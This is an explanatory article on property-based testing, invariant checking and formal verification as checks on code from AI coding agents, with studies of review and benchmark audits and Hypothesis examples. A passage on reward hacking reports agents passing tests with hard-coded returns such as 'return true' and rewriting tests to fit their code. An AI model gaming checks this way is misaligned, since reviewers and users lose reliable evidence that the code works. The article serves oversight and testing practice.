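# Property-based testing and invariant checking as oversight for code-writing agents

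## What it means to check an agent's code by machine

Property-based testing, invariant checking and formal verification use one program to check whether another is correct. Programmers more often use a simpler check: they run the code on an input they chose and compare the output with the answer they expected. The more demanding methods start from a general rule and either test it on many automatically generated inputs or prove mathematically that it holds for every possible input. Formal verification, which uses proof, was "a bit of a fringe pursuit" for decades (Kleppmann, 2025, *Prediction*). The need for all of these methods is now more pressing because AI systems write code faster than people can read it, and someone still has to decide whether to accept that code.

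### Coding agents and the volume of their code

A coding agent is a large language model that reads, writes and runs code in a loop to complete a task. The loop distinguishes it from a chatbot that only replies with a snippet of code. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) describes how the model can call tools that edit files, execute commands and run tests, and how it continues until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that let agents write every line of a product. From a single prompt, an agent in that project could reproduce a reported bug, fix it, check the fix by operating the application, open a pull request, answer comments on it and merge it. A pull request is a set of changes submitted for review, and merging it accepts those changes into the project's main code.

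Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic was merging as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, cites Anthropic's figure that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa adds that this does not mean they did eight times as much research.

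Elsewhere, too, the amount of code has grown much faster than the amount of finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Agents that work alongside the developer raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by only 20%. Each pull request therefore became about five times as long, if averages can be divided that way. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found smaller increases across 718 firms, 30% for lines of code and 23% for pull requests, probably in part because its figures include employees who did not take up the tools. Chen and Stratton found no statistically significant rise in finished work, which they attribute to code review: reviews took longer, more changes needed revision, and reviewers left more comments. Demirer and colleagues also blame the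 human stages, but they could measure quality only indirectly, and some of the extra code may not have been worth releasing.

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at one multinational software company. Respondents who found it hard to keep up with reviews outnumbered those who did not by 3.4 to 1. Since AI-assisted code writing arrived, 47% said they more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to, while 19% said this happened less often. Respondents who used AI to help with reviews did not report less difficulty keeping up.

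Public GitHub projects still review code, but machines do much of the reviewing. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review on 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests. But in repositories that held both kinds, agent-written changes were reviewed slightly more often than human-written ones, 71% against 65%. Among the reviewed changes, humans alone reviewed 8% of the agent-written ones and 25% of the human-written ones. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the share of repositories with agent pull requests that merged all of them unreviewed fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026. The reviewer may well be the agent that wrote the code. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a vendor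 of AI review tools, in which 47% said their organisations rely on agents to review the code those agents wrote.

People disagree about how far machine checks should replace human review. Monperrus argues that human review of agent code gives no real assurance and cannot keep pace, and would reserve it for high-risk changes, novel designs and code for which a named person is legally accountable. The software company StrongDM goes further. Its rules, set out in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026), forbid humans to review code. By contrast, Newman and colleagues point to guidelines from the Debian operating-system project and the security foundation OWASP that require human review of every pull request.

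Monperrus concedes that a second language model reviewing the code may miss the same mistake the first one made, because models of the same family may share blind spots. In the checks described below, someone states what the code must do and a program tries to refute or prove that statement, rather than a person or model reading the code. Lopopolo's team worked partly in this way, "enforcing invariants, not micromanaging implementations", although the agent also wrote the programs that enforced the invariants.

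### A sorting function that loses elements

Suppose someone asks an agent for a function that sorts a list of whole numbers, and the agent produces this:

```python
def my_sort(xs):
    return sorted(set(xs))
```

The function turns the list into a set and sorts the set. A set keeps one copy of each element, so repeated elements vanish without an error message: `[3, 1, 3]` comes back as `[1, 3]`. It is an easy slip to overlook, since the code is short, it runs, and its output always looks sorted. Here is a test for it:

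```python
assert my_sort([3, 1, 2]) == [1, 2, 3]
```

The test passes, although the function is wrong. This is an example test, which compares the output for one fixed input with one expected output. Most unit tests, the small tests programmers write for individual functions, are example tests. Adding more examples helps only if one of them contains a repeated element, and a programmer who had thought of repeats would probably have handled them in the code. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues make this point about edge cases in general in *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*. The lists they use to explain example tests, `[2, 10, 5, 4]`, `[1, 3, 2]` and `[1, 0, -5]`, have no repeated elements, so `my_sort` would pass on all three.

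A property is a statement about a program's behaviour that must hold for every valid input. For sorting whole numbers, two properties are enough. Let x be the input list and y the output list, with m elements:

- **Order:** yᵢ ≤ yᵢ₊₁ for every i from 1 to m − 1.
- **Same elements:** every value occurs in y exactly as many times as in x.

Neither property is enough alone. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies the order property, because an empty list has no neighbours that could be out of order. A function that returns its input unchanged satisfies the same-elements property. The output of `my_sort` is always in order, so only the same-elements property exposes its bug. For `[3, 1, 3]`, the value 3 occurs twice in the input but once in the output. Maaz and colleagues print an example property test that checks only order. That is fine for an illustration, but as an acceptance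 test it would let through both `my_sort` and the function that returns an empty list.

Only one y satisfies both properties for a given x. The same-elements property means that y is a rearrangement of x. The order property then requires y to begin with the smallest value in x, repeated as often as it occurs in x, followed by the next smallest, and so on.

This argument depends on the elements being plain numbers. If a program sorts records by one field, such as people by age, two people aged 30 can come out in either order and both properties still hold. Checking that they keep their original order requires a third property, called stability. The properties also cover only the result, so a function that takes an hour to sort ten numbers, or deletes a file along the way, can still satisfy them.

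### Oracles, invariants and specifications

In testing, an oracle is whatever decides whether an output is right. In the example test, the oracle is the expected list `[1, 2, 3]`, which someone had to work out beforehand. The two properties can act as an oracle without anyone knowing the sorted list in advance. A trusted reference program, such as Python's built-in `sorted`, can also be an oracle, and so can a person. If nobody has written down what the code is for, a person may be the only oracle. Maaz and colleagues reported to the maintainers of python-dateutil, a date-handling library, that its `easter` function returned some dates that were not Sundays. The maintainers replied that they intended this behaviour, which came from a difference between calendar systems.

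An invariant is a condition that must stay true at a given point in a program or throughout its run. The two sorting properties relate the input to the output, whereas an invariant can describe the state in between. For example, insertion sort takes the elements one at a time and inserts each in order among the earlier ones. After step k, the first k elements are in order and the whole list still holds the original elements. When k reaches the length of the list, that invariant amounts to the two properties. A program can check the condition at every step and stop when it fails, which makes the fault easier to locate than a wrong final result does. Writers use the term loosely. Maaz and colleagues write "property or invariant" for a single idea, and Lopopolo's invariants are mostly rules about how the code is organised, such as which layers of the product may depend on which.

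A specification is a statement of what a program must do. A formal specification consists of preconditions on inputs and postconditions on results, written in a notation exact enough for a machine to use. For the sorting function, the precondition is that the input is a list of whole numbers, and the two properties are the postconditions. The precondition excludes lists containing NaN ("not a number"), a special value among Python's decimal numbers (floats). Every ≤ comparison with NaN is false, so no arrangement of 1 and NaN counts as ordered. A specification that allowed such lists would have to state what the function should do with them.

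### One input, many inputs, all inputs

The three kinds of check differ first in how many inputs they cover. An example test covers one input, while a property-based test uses a piece of code called a generator to produce many. It checks the property on each input and reports any counterexample, meaning an input on which the property fails.

Every list with a repeated element is a counterexample for `my_sort`, but the test reveals the fault only if it generates such a list. If the generator draws five numbers at random from 1 to 10, about 70% of its lists contain a repeat, and the test fails almost at once. If it draws them from 1 to 1,000,000, only about one list in 100,000 contains a repeat, and several hundred trials will very probably all pass.

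Formal verification removes that dependence on luck. It means proving by machine that a program meets a formal specification on every input the specification covers. A program called a verifier checks the proof. Kleppmann stresses that the guarantee extends to odd cases nobody thought to test. No valid proof exists for `my_sort`, however rare repeats are in practice, because the claim that it meets its specification is false.

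| Check | Inputs covered | Outcome for `my_sort` |
|---|---|---|
| Example test on `[3, 1, 2]` | One | Passes |
| Property-based test of both properties | As many as the generator produces | Fails once a list with a repeat turns up |
| Formal verification of both properties | Every list of whole numbers | No proof possible |

This ranking assumes that each check requires the right properties. If the specification for `my_sort` required only that the output be in order, a verifier would accept a proof that `my_sort` meets it on every list of whole numbers. It would also accept a proof for a function that always returns an empty list. A single example test on `[3, 1, 3]` would reject both functions. Kleppmann would prefer a proof to human review of AI-generated code, but expects that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty will shift to knowing whether the proved properties are the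 ones people cared about.

### Passing the check without doing the task

The fault in `my_sort` is a plain mistake. An agent can also pass a check by fitting its code to the check. For example, it could pass the test on `[3, 1, 2]` with a function whose entire body is `return [1, 2, 3]`. Passing a check in a way that defeats its purpose, intentionally or not, is called reward hacking. The name comes from reinforcement learning, a training method that scores a model's attempts and reinforces whatever scored well.

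McCarthy recalls that soon after StrongDM stopped writing code by hand, its agent began to take shortcuts, and says that `return true` is a great way to pass narrowly written tests. The agent can also rewrite a test in the codebase to match the code. StrongDM responded by writing "scenarios" that describe what users should be able to do, and by keeping many of them outside the codebase. McCarthy gives no figures for how well this has worked.

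Properties rule out `return [1, 2, 3]`, since a fixed answer fails on almost every generated list. Wrong code can still pass, sometimes because of how the programmer wrote the test. Suppose the test calls the function and then compares the result with the list it passed in. A Python function can change the list it receives, so one that empties the list and returns it would satisfy both properties, because the empty result is in order and has the same elements as the now-empty input. Comparing the result with a copy made before the call prevents this and takes only one extra line, but the programmer has to anticipate the problem.

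How strongly a passed check supports accepting code that nobody has read therefore depends on whether these checks catch faults that human reviewers and example tests miss, and on how far an agent can satisfy them without doing the task.

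## What human review and ordinary tests let through

Property-based tests and proofs take effort to set up, which is worthwhile only if they catch faults that would otherwise get through. Most projects now rely on people reading the code and on example tests. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how many faults each method misses in AI-written code.

### People looking for planted faults

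In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people who knew at least basic Python six short tasks each and a coding agent to write the code. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a fault that made the supplied checks fail, which participants readily noticed. In the remaining two, the code passed the supplied checks but broke a less obvious requirement or failed on an edge case. The instructions stated that the checks covered only basic functionality, and participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. They found and fixed 28 of the 71 faults that the checks missed (39%).

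That rate doesn't generalize to all human review, since it ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. People who rated themselves advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults and self-rated beginners fixed 17%, but the groups had only seven and six people. The rate also rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their first three solutions did.

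People who missed a fault were usually confident in their work, rating their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 failures. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on the task, compared with 10.8 minutes when they caught the fault. More time would not necessarily have helped, because people who found a fault also needed time to fix it.

The task with the 75% success rate involved adding up a member's charges. The agent's function ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example, or asking the agent to check its work, would not necessarily reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each participant got towards evidence of that kind, and their counts account for all 43 failures:

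| What the participant did | Faults left in the code |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| Checked in general terms, for example by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible but different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the fault but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the fault but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

In about four-fifths of the failures (the top three rows), the participant never produced evidence of the fault. Most of these participants did check the code, but they checked the wrong things.

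Seeing checks fail seemed to make participants more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came right after a task with failing checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had just six people, so this result is only suggestive.

### Size, complexity and trust in the AI

The tasks in that experiment were single functions, and larger changes are harder to review. An older experiment with 50 software developers, *Working Memory, Code Ordering and Code Review Performance*, found that reviewers did better on smaller changes. Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, asked 385 participants to accept or reject a proposed code revision. Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. Both results are relevant to agents' work because pull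 requests became about five times as long in the projects that Demirer and colleagues followed.

Developers say they are stricter with AI-written code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners for *Plausible Is Not Enough*, and 65% said they start with less trust in an AI-authored pull request than in a human one. If they still had doubts, 44% would block approval of an AI-authored change, compared with 19% for a human-authored one.

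In experiments, reviewers showed little of this strictness. Singh and colleagues labelled the revisions as human-written or AI-written and found no statistically supported effect on reviewers' decisions. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers reviewed four pieces of code. A note that the author had used AI did not change their ratings, but they rated the same code higher when it was attributed to a senior colleague. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners. They looked at code for longer when it carried an AI label, up to 60% longer for more complex code, but did not scan it more closely.

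Butler et al. and Khojah et al. both used code with planted faults, but neither group reports how many of them reviewers found. Butler et al. mention that some engineers left no comment on faulty code. Partway through the study, they began requiring at least one comment.

Trusting an agent may do the most harm when the reviewer knows little about the code. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) found that developers tended to trust agents when working with unfamiliar tools. One developer reviewed every line of a feature in Go, a language they had not known a month earlier, and then shipped it. The developer said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." A review like this gives a project very little evidence that the code is correct.

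### Patches that passed the tests but not the maintainers

Much of the evidence about ordinary tests comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. An agent receives the issue and the code as it stood at the time, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). The issue counts as solved if the patch passes the project's existing tests and those added with the developers' own fix. These are mostly example tests.

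In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches written by five models. Most of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests, and METR did not tell the maintainers who had written each one. METR estimates that maintainers would have declined to merge roughly half of the patches that passed.

That estimate corrects for the maintainers' inconsistency. METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, and they approved 68% of these. METR then divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% approval scores 50%. Without the correction, maintainers approved only a third to a half as many patches as passed the tests.

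Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches did not resolve the issue or contained bugs, some broke other code, and some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. A better test could have caught only the functional failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much better than its predecessor, yet more of its test-passing patches failed on core functionality. GPT-5 did worse on code quality than the Claude models.

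METR also estimated the task length, measured by the time a person would need, at which an agent fails half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when success was measured by the tests and about 8 minutes when maintainers judged it. METR considers the size of this gap reliable, but not the trend over time.

The study has limits that could bias its results in either direction. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after review. The maintainers could not run the projects' automatic tests and had to rely on METR's assurance that the patches had passed. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current agents may well do better. The patches were also small, with the human fixes changing about 17 lines on average.

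### Recounting the solved tasks

Maintainers' time is expensive, so other researchers have written stronger tests and rerun the old patches against them. This approach goes back to EvalPlus (2023), which gave two sets of short programming problems about 80 times as many tests.

*UTBoost* (2025) did the same for SWE-bench, using a language model to write the additional tests. It identified 36 issues whose tests were too weak. In SWE-bench Verified, 92 of 584 patches that had passed (15.7%) turned out to be wrong, as did 170 of 599 (28.4%) in SWE-bench Lite, a different selection of issues. The 584 are only a small part of the patches that had passed, so these percentages are not shares of all solved tasks. UTBoost's tests lowered the scores of the top four agents by about one percentage point each.

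Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, found far more. Their method has two stages:

1. A language model writes new tests for an issue and loosens any that depend on incidental details of the official fix. A program then traces which lines affect the changed code or depend on it. Where no test runs such a line, the model writes one that does.
2. The model writes patches that are deliberately wrong but pass the original tests. If one of these also passes the new tests, the model adds a test that rejects it. This is a form of mutation testing, which means planting small faults in a program and counting how many of them its tests detect.

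The method strengthened the tests for half of the 500 issues. The top 30 agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and 2,184 of these (19.8%) failed the new ones. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) repeated the count from the released results for 39 agents and got 18.6%.

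A patch that fails a stronger test may still be correct, because the test may check something the issue did not require. Shen and colleagues inspected 60 patches to Django, a web framework, that had passed the original tests but failed the stronger ones. They reclassified eight as correct, mostly because the test checked a detail such as the wording of a message. Of 30 patches that had passed all the tests, they reclassified three as wrong because each failed on an input that none of the tests used. That left 55 wrong patches, and for 32 of them a language model judged that the issue might not require the behaviour the failing test checks.

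At most 23 of the original 60 patches remain wrong beyond dispute. If that proportion held across the benchmark, about 7% of passing patches would be clearly wrong, rather than the headline 19%. This rough calculation comes from one project and rests partly on a language model's judgement, but it fits with earlier audits. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites one that found 7.8% of passing patches incorrect across three systems, and a manual reading of one agent's patches that found 12.75% incorrect. The fairest summary is probably that 7% to 20% of passing patches in this benchmark are wrong, depending largely on how much one expects an agent to infer from a brief issue.

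OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that the benchmarks' original tests can also be too strict, because developers wrote them to validate one particular change. But when METR's maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 issues, they found a valid patch for only one of those issues.

Shen and colleagues mainly wanted to test AI reviewers on these patches. Three Claude models reviewed each patch at three levels of effort, and they could run the code and write their own tests. Even at the best setting, the reviewing model accepted 45% of the wrong patches. Across all settings, the models accepted wrong patches in 290 of 495 reviews and rejected correct ones in 27 of 315. The doubt about the 32 patches applies to these figures too, since accepting a patch that does everything the issue asked is hardly a mistake.

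### Why the faults survive

Duma and colleagues found no recorded review on most agent-written pull requests. Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran (2026), in *The Quiet Contributions*, collected 4,762 pull requests, written by five agents, that had drawn no comments or discussion. Someone may have read these pull requests without writing anything, so the lack of a record is weak evidence that nobody looked.

It is also unclear how much damage thin review does. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found that developers at one company submitted a bug fix within a week of merging an AI-written change 5.3 percentage points more often than after other changes. But they also submitted new features 4.8 points more often, so they were simply busier. The data link changes to later fixes only loosely and exclude faults that nobody has noticed. Still, the result counts against the idea that unread agent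 code is full of faults that surface within days.

Other faults escape reviewers who do read the code, because nothing in it looks wrong. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted bugs that break professional conventions. One function should call for aircraft maintenance when either flight hours or flight cycles reach their limit, but the faulty version required both. Only someone who knows the rule can tell that the "and" in the code should be "or". AI reviewers detected between 0% and 100% of such bugs, depending on how obscure the convention was and which model family was used. The experiment used only five functions and no human reviewers, so it illustrates the problem but does not measure how often people miss such bugs. Patches that break code elsewhere in a project are similarly hard to spot, because the reviewer has to know about code that the patch does not show.

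Tests miss a different kind of fault, which arises when the person or agent that wrote the test understood the task in the same way as the author of the code. Yu and colleagues give an example from a Django issue, where the task was to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which must be text. The developers' test used the password `secret`. Their own fix also converted other values to text, so that a password stored as a number would work, but no test checked this. Agents wrote 25 patches without the conversion, and all 25 passed. Whether these patches are wrong is debatable, because the issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, does not mention numeric passwords. The test could not settle the question because its author had tried only a text password.

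The risk grows when an agent writes both the code and the tests. An agent that wrongly treats refunds as having no effect on a balance will write a function that ignores them and a test that expects the wrong total. Some of Dissanayake's participants asked the agent for tests and then ran them, which does not protect against this. Relying on a person to check the tests is not safe either. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), 86 programmers recognized only 49% of incorrect generated assertions as incorrect.

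These causes need different remedies. An automatic check that runs on every change covers code that nobody reads. It helps with the aircraft rule only if someone has written the rule down, and with a misunderstanding only if the check's writer understands the task better than the code's writer did.

### No direct comparison with property-based tests

No published study appears to have compared human reviewers with property-based tests on the same faults, so any claim that one catches more than the other rests on indirect evidence.

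Some of that evidence favours property-based tests. In Dissanayake's experiment, most people who missed a fault had never tried an input that would reveal it, and five tried one but overlooked the wrong result. A property-based test does not depend on anyone picking the right input or noticing a wrong number. The three Django patches also support using such tests, since they passed even the strengthened tests but failed on an input nobody had tried. For the refunds task, the property would simply be that adding a charge and an equal refund must leave the balance unchanged. But someone has to think of it, and a participant who never thought to try a refund might not have written that property either.

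The recounts show that stronger tests catch faults that weaker tests miss. Nobody asked people to review those patches first, so the recounts can't show whether tests catch faults that people miss. They also include, almost by definition, only faults that some test can expose. The closest comparison comes from METR's maintainers, who found functional faults in patches that had already passed example tests. This suggests that human review still adds something to ordinary tests. Properties might also have caught those faults, but no property would have caught the patches that the maintainers rejected as badly written.

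The percentages also can't be compared directly, because the 39% in Dissanayake's experiment is a share of planted faults in short functions, while the 19.8% in Yu's is a share of passing patches to large projects. A fair trial would give both methods the same patches and the same amount of time, and the people writing properties would work from the issue alone. Because a method could catch every fault by rejecting every patch, the trial would also have to count how many correct patches each method rejected.

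## Writing a property-based test

To write a property-based test, a programmer chooses a property and describes the valid inputs. A library then generates inputs, runs the test on them and simplifies any input that makes it fail. In *QuickCheck*, Claessen and Hughes (2000) described the library they wrote for Haskell, which made this way of testing popular. The most widely used library today is Hypothesis, for Python. Its creator, David MacIver, now works at Antithesis, a testing company that released a Rust library that takes the same approach in 2026 and plans others for Go, C++, OCaml and TypeScript.

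A Hypothesis test of `my_sort`, the sorting function that loses repeated elements, looks like this:

```python
from collections import Counter
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(st.lists(st.integers()))
def test_my_sort(xs):
    original = list(xs)
    ys = my_sort(xs)
    assert all(a <= b for a, b in zip(ys, ys[1:]))
    assert Counter(ys) == Counter(original)
```

The `@given` line describes the valid inputs, here lists of whole numbers. The test copies the list, calls `my_sort`, and checks that the result is in order and has the same elements as the input, using `Counter` to count how often each value occurs.

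### Choosing the property

Most properties belong to one of five kinds:

| Kind | What must hold | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant | Some feature of the data stays the same | `len(my_sort(xs)) == len(xs)` |
| Round trip | An operation and its inverse restore the input | `decode(encode(s)) == s` |
| Comparison with a reference program | Trusted code gives the same answer | `my_sort(xs) == sorted(xs)` |
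| Relation between two runs (metamorphic) | A known change to the input has a known effect on the output | `my_sort(xs[::-1]) == my_sort(xs)`, where `xs[::-1]` is the list in reverse |
| Rules over a sequence of calls (stateful) | The rule holds after any series of operations | After any pushes and pops, a stack holds the same items as a plain list that went through the same steps |

A test can check the whole output in one line by comparing it with the output of a reference program, as the example on the Hypothesis website does with `sorted`. The comparison requires a program that already does the job, which often exists when someone rewrites old code or replaces a slow version with a fast one. A stateful test generates a sequence of calls rather than a single value, so it can find faults that appear only when operations happen in a certain order.

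A property can be true and look reasonable but still miss a fault. `my_sort` passes the metamorphic test in the table because it drops the repeats from both lists. It also passes a test that sorting twice gives the same result as sorting once. Claessen and Hughes give three laws for a function that reverses a list. One is a round trip, in which reversing a list twice restores the original, but a function that returns its input unchanged also satisfies this law. The other two are that reversing a one-element list changes nothing, and that reversing two joined lists gives the reversed second list followed by the reversed first. Only the correct function satisfies both of these laws, since any finite list can be built by joining one-element lists.

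Even the tools' developers can choose a property that is too weak. The opening sorting test in one copy of the Hypothesis documentation compares the set of input values with the set of output values, so `my_sort` would pass.

### Describing the valid inputs

A generator, which Hypothesis calls a strategy, should cover every input the specification allows and no others. If it produces invalid inputs, the test fails on cases that the code never has to handle. If it leaves out valid inputs, the test can't find faults in how the code handles them. Adding `unique=True` to the list strategy above would limit it to lists without repeats, and `my_sort` would then pass however long the test ran.

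When an input has to meet a condition, the simplest approach is to generate inputs freely and discard those that don't meet it. The Hypothesis documentation describes `.filter()` and `assume()` for this. But discarding can skew the mix of inputs that remain. Claessen and Hughes tested a function that inserts a number into an ordered list, discarding generated lists that were not in order, and QuickCheck reported 100 passed tests. In one such run, 49% of the lists were empty and 32% had one element, so only 19 of the 100 tests inserted into a longer list. Short lists are often in order by chance, but a random list of ten different numbers is in order only about once in 3.6 million tries.

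Building valid inputs directly is better. In Hypothesis, `st.lists(st.integers()).map(sorted)` generates a list and sorts it, so Hypothesis doesn't have to discard unsorted lists. For inputs that depend on each other, such as a start date and a later end date, the programmer can use `@composite` to write a strategy that chooses the first value, then the second from the values the first allows.

### How the libraries generate inputs

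QuickCheck builds complicated generators from simple ones. The first integer generator in the paper picks a number from −20 to 20, and a list generator repeatedly either adds another element or stops. By default, QuickCheck runs each test on 100 inputs. It starts with small inputs and raises a size limit as it goes, which adds variety and makes the first counterexample more likely to be small.

The size limit also keeps generators of nested data from running forever. Claessen and Hughes describe a generator for trees that chooses a leaf one time in three and otherwise chooses a branch, which needs two more trees. The probability q that this generator finishes satisfies q = 1/3 + (2/3)q², because a branch finishes only if both of its subtrees do. The solution that applies is q = 1/2, so without the limit half of all attempts would never end.

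Hypothesis includes values from a list of constants that often trigger bugs, so it doesn't draw evenly from all possible values. In December 2025 its developers added two strings to the list, `__dict__` and `__proto__`, which have special meanings in Python and JavaScript.

### Shrinking the failure

Random inputs are often long and hard to read. Suppose `test_my_sort` first fails on `[812, -7, 44, 812, 3]`. Shrinking means trying simpler versions of this list and keeping each one that still fails. Removing −7, 44 and 3 leaves `[812, 812]`. Changing only one of these numbers would remove the repeat and make the test pass, so a shrinker that changes one number at a time gets stuck. *Honey I shrunk the clones* (MacIver, 2015) describes how Hypothesis 1.0 solved this by simplifying all copies of a value together. The list then shrinks to `[0, 0]`.

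In many libraries modelled on QuickCheck, programmers have to write a shrinking function for each data type they define. Goldstein, Cutler and colleagues (2024), in *Property-Based Testing in Practice*, interviewed 30 developers at Jane Street, a financial technology firm that makes heavy use of property-based tests. One said, "I hate writing shrinkers." Another warned that a shrinker can easily produce invalid inputs, which make the test fail for the wrong reason.

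Hypothesis avoids this by shrinking the random choices that produced the input, as *Test-Case Reduction via Test-Case Generation* (MacIver and Donaldson, 2020) explains. Every generated value comes from a sequence of random bits, and running the generator on the same bits recreates the value. Hypothesis looks for a shorter sequence that still makes the test fail. Among sequences of equal length, it prefers the one that comes first in dictionary order, with 0 before 1.

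Their worked example is a program that crashes on lopsided trees, meaning trees in which the two sides of some branch differ in height by more than one. The generator reads one bit at a time. A 1 creates a branch, followed by its left and right subtrees, and a 0 creates a leaf. Shrinking went as follows:

1. The first failing tree came from a sequence of 25 bits.
2. Hypothesis replaced a long stretch of bits with a shorter one, which collapsed a whole subtree into a leaf and left 15 bits.
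3. A second replacement of the same kind left seven bits, `1011000`.
4. Swapping two bits gave `1010100`, which comes earlier in the order.

The final tree has three branches and four leaves, and no smaller tree is lopsided enough to cause the crash. Hypothesis found it without any code written for trees. Because the generator rebuilds every candidate, the shrunk input also meets whatever conditions the generator guarantees. The method can be noticeably slower than others. In general, it finds an input that none of its steps can simplify further, which may not be the simplest possible.

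A well-shrunk counterexample can show where the fault is. *Property-based testing in Python* (de Oliveira, Corgozinho and colleagues, 2026) describes a deliberately faulty addition function that subtracts whenever its first number exceeds 10,000. When Hypothesis tests whether x + y equals y + x, it reports a failure at x = 10001 and y = 1, just past the threshold. But the simplest failure can also mislead. Goldstein and colleagues give the example of a test whose counterexample shrinks to the pair (0, 0). A developer might conclude that every pair fails, when only pairs that begin with 0 do.

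### Keeping the counterexample

A counterexample shows that the code violates the property, but either may be wrong. One Jane Street developer pointed out that properties sometimes fail because the specification is mistaken. Someone therefore has to decide which to correct.

Once the code is fixed, the counterexample should stay in the test suite as a regression test, in case the same fault comes back. According to Hypothesis' *Replaying failed tests*, Hypothesis automatically saves each failing input and tries it again on the next run before generating new ones. By default it saves them in a folder on the machine that ran the test, so a colleague, or an agent working in a fresh copy of the project, may not have them. Hypothesis' *Reproducing failures* explains how to keep an input permanently by copying it into the test itself. For `my_sort`, adding the line `@example([0, 0])` above the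 test makes Hypothesis try that list on every run. De Oliveira and colleagues found `@example` in only 19 of the 367 Hypothesis tests they examined.

### The chance of finding a fault

Suppose that a share p of the inputs from a generator trigger a fault. A single input misses the fault with probability 1 − p. If the inputs are independent, n of them all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one finds it is

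1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For `my_sort`, p is the share of lists that contain a repeat. If each list has ten numbers, each drawn from 1,000 equally likely values, the second number differs from the first with probability 999/1000, the third differs from both with probability 998/1000, and so on down to 991/1000 for the tenth. Multiplying these gives about 0.956, so 4.4% of lists contain a repeat, and a run of 100 lists will expose the fault with probability 1 − 0.956¹⁰⁰, or about 98.9%.

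Other ranges give very different results for the same lists of ten numbers:

| Each number drawn evenly from | Lists with a repeat | Fault found in 10 tries | Fault found in 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 to 20 | 70% | Over 99.99% | Almost certainly |
| 1,000 values | 4.4% | 36% | 98.9% |
| 1,000,000 values | 0.0045% | 0.045% | 0.45% |
| All 64-bit integers | About 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ % | Almost never | Almost never |

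With 64-bit integers, a computer testing a million lists a second would take around 13,000 years on average to generate a list with a repeated integer. The code and the two properties are the same in every row, so the generator matters as much as the property.

A narrow range can miss other faults. A generator limited to −20 to 20 produces repeats at once but could never find the fault in the addition function above, which needs a number over 10,000. That is a good reason for libraries to mix small, large and special values, as Hypothesis does. Its built-in list strategy produces lists with repeats, so the odds in the bottom row don't apply to `test_my_sort`. The formula is only a guide to how real libraries behave, because of this mixing and because QuickCheck changes the size of its inputs as it runs.

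If a fraction p of the generated inputs would trigger a fault, finding it with 95% probability takes about 3/p inputs, so 100 passing inputs are good evidence only against faults that at least 3% of inputs would trigger. Finding a fault that one input in 10,000 triggers would take about 30,000 inputs. Hypothesis runs 100 inputs by default, but when projects in de Oliveira's sample set their own number, the most common choice was 10. With ten lists drawn from 1,000 values, the test would probably miss the fault in `my_sort`.

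Sometimes a better property can make up for a poor generator. Consider the rule that sorting a list joined to itself must give twice as many elements as sorting the list once:

```python
len(my_sort(xs + xs)) == 2 * len(my_sort(xs))
```

Joining the list to itself creates repeats, so `my_sort` fails on every list except the empty one, whatever range the numbers come from. But the programmer has to think of repeats, and someone who does could just as easily adjust the generator.

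### Tests that people have written

The best evidence on how well property-based tests work in ordinary projects comes from Ravi and Coblenz (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python*. They studied 426 programs that use Hypothesis and planted small faults in 40 projects to see which tests detected them. On average, a property-based test found about 50 times as many faults as a unit test.

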